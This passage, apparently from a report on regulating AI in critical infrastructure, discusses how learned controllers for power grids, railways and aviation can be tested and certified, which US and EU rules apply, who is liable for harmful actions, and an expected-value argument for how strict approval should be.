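A test at $x=-1$ switches both units off and a test at $x=2$ switches both on, so coverage is complete. Both tests pass, with the expected outputs of 0 and 1, but at $x=1.8$ the output is 1.8, which is wrong. Tracing fails too, because no requirement explains why one weight is 5 and not 4. Formal verification would find the wrong output, but it can only check properties that engineers have managed to write down. "The picture shows a person on the track" is not such a property, so learned perception is harder to certify than a small voltage policy.

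Aviation authorities are working on replacements. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed "learning assurance", which adds evidence about training data, the training process and the conditions of use. A 2024 roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration separates systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in operation. Neither document is binding. For now, the most practical approach is to keep the safety function in conventional equipment, such as an interlocking that protects trains from a learned dispatcher's mistakes. The dispatcher then doesn't have to be shown to fail at most once per billion hours. This approach doesn't work for an agent that gives aircraft instructions, because it has no interlocking behind it.

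### Rules and guidance in the United States

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the high-voltage grid that become binding in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. These standards require certified operators in control rooms and an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes, whatever software the company uses. They do not cover local distribution, so the example feeder would come under state regulators and the technical rules for connecting inverters.

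NERC's white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, described by the American Public Power Association, is a study and not a standard. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Department of Energy, focus on how AI could benefit reliability. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, takes a cautious approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), where machine learning gives operators recommendations during critical moments.

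The most practical guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners in six other countries. It advises operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether they need AI, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. CISA warns that models can drift, false alarms can distract staff, and operators can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. It adds that regulators may require records of AI decisions that are hard to produce. No federal rule requires companies to follow this guidance, but a company that ignored it would find that decision hard to defend afterwards.

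| Document | Status | Use in a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| NERC reliability standards | Binding on the high-voltage grid | Duties that the controller must not prevent staff from meeting |
| NERC white paper and comments | Not binding | Background |
| CISA principles | Guidance | Checklist of risks |
| Federal railway signalling rules | Binding | Test against the previous system |
| Federal manual on signs and signals | Binding on public roads | Fixed limits on what a controller may display |
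| Federal aviation roadmap on AI | Not binding | Direction of future approval |

The railway rules contain the clearest acceptance test. Under 49 CFR Part 236, a railroad that introduces a new processor-based signalling product must show "with a high degree of confidence" that risk will not exceed its previous level. The rule does not cover every dispatching aid, but an operator could adopt the same test for any learned controller.

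### Who answers for a harmful action

Four parties may have contributed to the voltage oscillation on the feeder. The developer wrote the agents and specified a maximum delay, the distribution company approved them, the manufacturer sent out the update, and a household owns the inverter that installed it.

The AI Act assigns duties but does not compensate victims. The developer is responsible for the design and the instructions. The company, as "deployer", must follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers and monitor the system. If it substantially modifies the agents, for example by retraining them, it can also take on the developer's duties. A household using its inverter privately is not a deployer. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the European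 Union has now made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. A rule on announcing software updates belongs in that agreement.

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to compensation claims over products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A court may presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. In the United States, compensation depends on state law and the utility's terms of service, which often limit its liability.

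The distribution company should answer to its customers first and recover the cost from whoever broke an agreement. It alone can observe the whole feeder and switch all the agents off, and a customer with a broken refrigerator cannot investigate four parties. To recover the cost, it needs a record of each agent's reading, proposed action and executed action, along with the software version and feeder configuration at the time. It also needs one named party for each assumption in the safety case:

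| Assumption | Who can keep it true |
|---|---|
| The slope never exceeds 0.4 | Developer |
| Delay stays within two steps | Inverter manufacturer |
| The feeder keeps its approved configuration | Distribution company |
| No one adds an unregistered inverter | Owner and installer |

### How strict approval should be

A defect in a shared policy can appear everywhere at once, which is a strong reason for strict approval. Old controllers with different faults rarely fail together, but a thousand feeders running the same agents may all oscillate after one update. Staff also know how the old controllers fail, while a learned controller may fail in ways nobody has rehearsed.

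Delay has risks too, because the existing controller keeps making mistakes. On Interstate 24, the old rules failed to issue about a quarter of the warnings drivers needed, compared with about one in nine for the learned policy. During the Iberian blackout, long-used conventional relays and manual procedures made the voltage rise faster or reacted too slowly. An authority that demands a flawless record from the new controller without examining the old one's may keep the more dangerous controller in use.

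Suppose the existing controller causes ten harmful events a year. A new one would cause eight if it works as expected, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a hidden fault and would cause events at a rate of 30 a year. If the operator would notice the fault and switch back within three months, approval changes the expected number of events in the first year by

$$0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 20 \times 0.25 = -1.3.$$

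Waiting a year for more tests would therefore lead to 1.3 more events than approving now. If the operator would need the whole year to notice a problem, approving now would instead add 0.2 events, and waiting would be slightly better. Good monitoring and a rehearsed rollback can thus justify approval on evidence that would otherwise be too weak.

The calculation changes when a single failure can be catastrophic. Suppose a faulty version also had a 2 per cent chance, before it was withdrawn, of causing a blackout as harmful as 1,000 ordinary events. This would add 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2 expected events, so approval would cause a net increase of 0.7 expected events even with quick detection. A transmission operator therefore needs stronger evidence than a road authority whose guards keep every speed limit within a familiar range.

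Whether the evidence is sufficient also depends on how many feeders the approval covers. If a fault would damage appliances in ten homes per feeder, approving a thousand feeders rather than one puts 10,000 homes at risk instead of ten. A regulator can reasonably accept the safety case above for a single feeder but refuse to extend it to the next hundred until the company shows that it hears about every software update.
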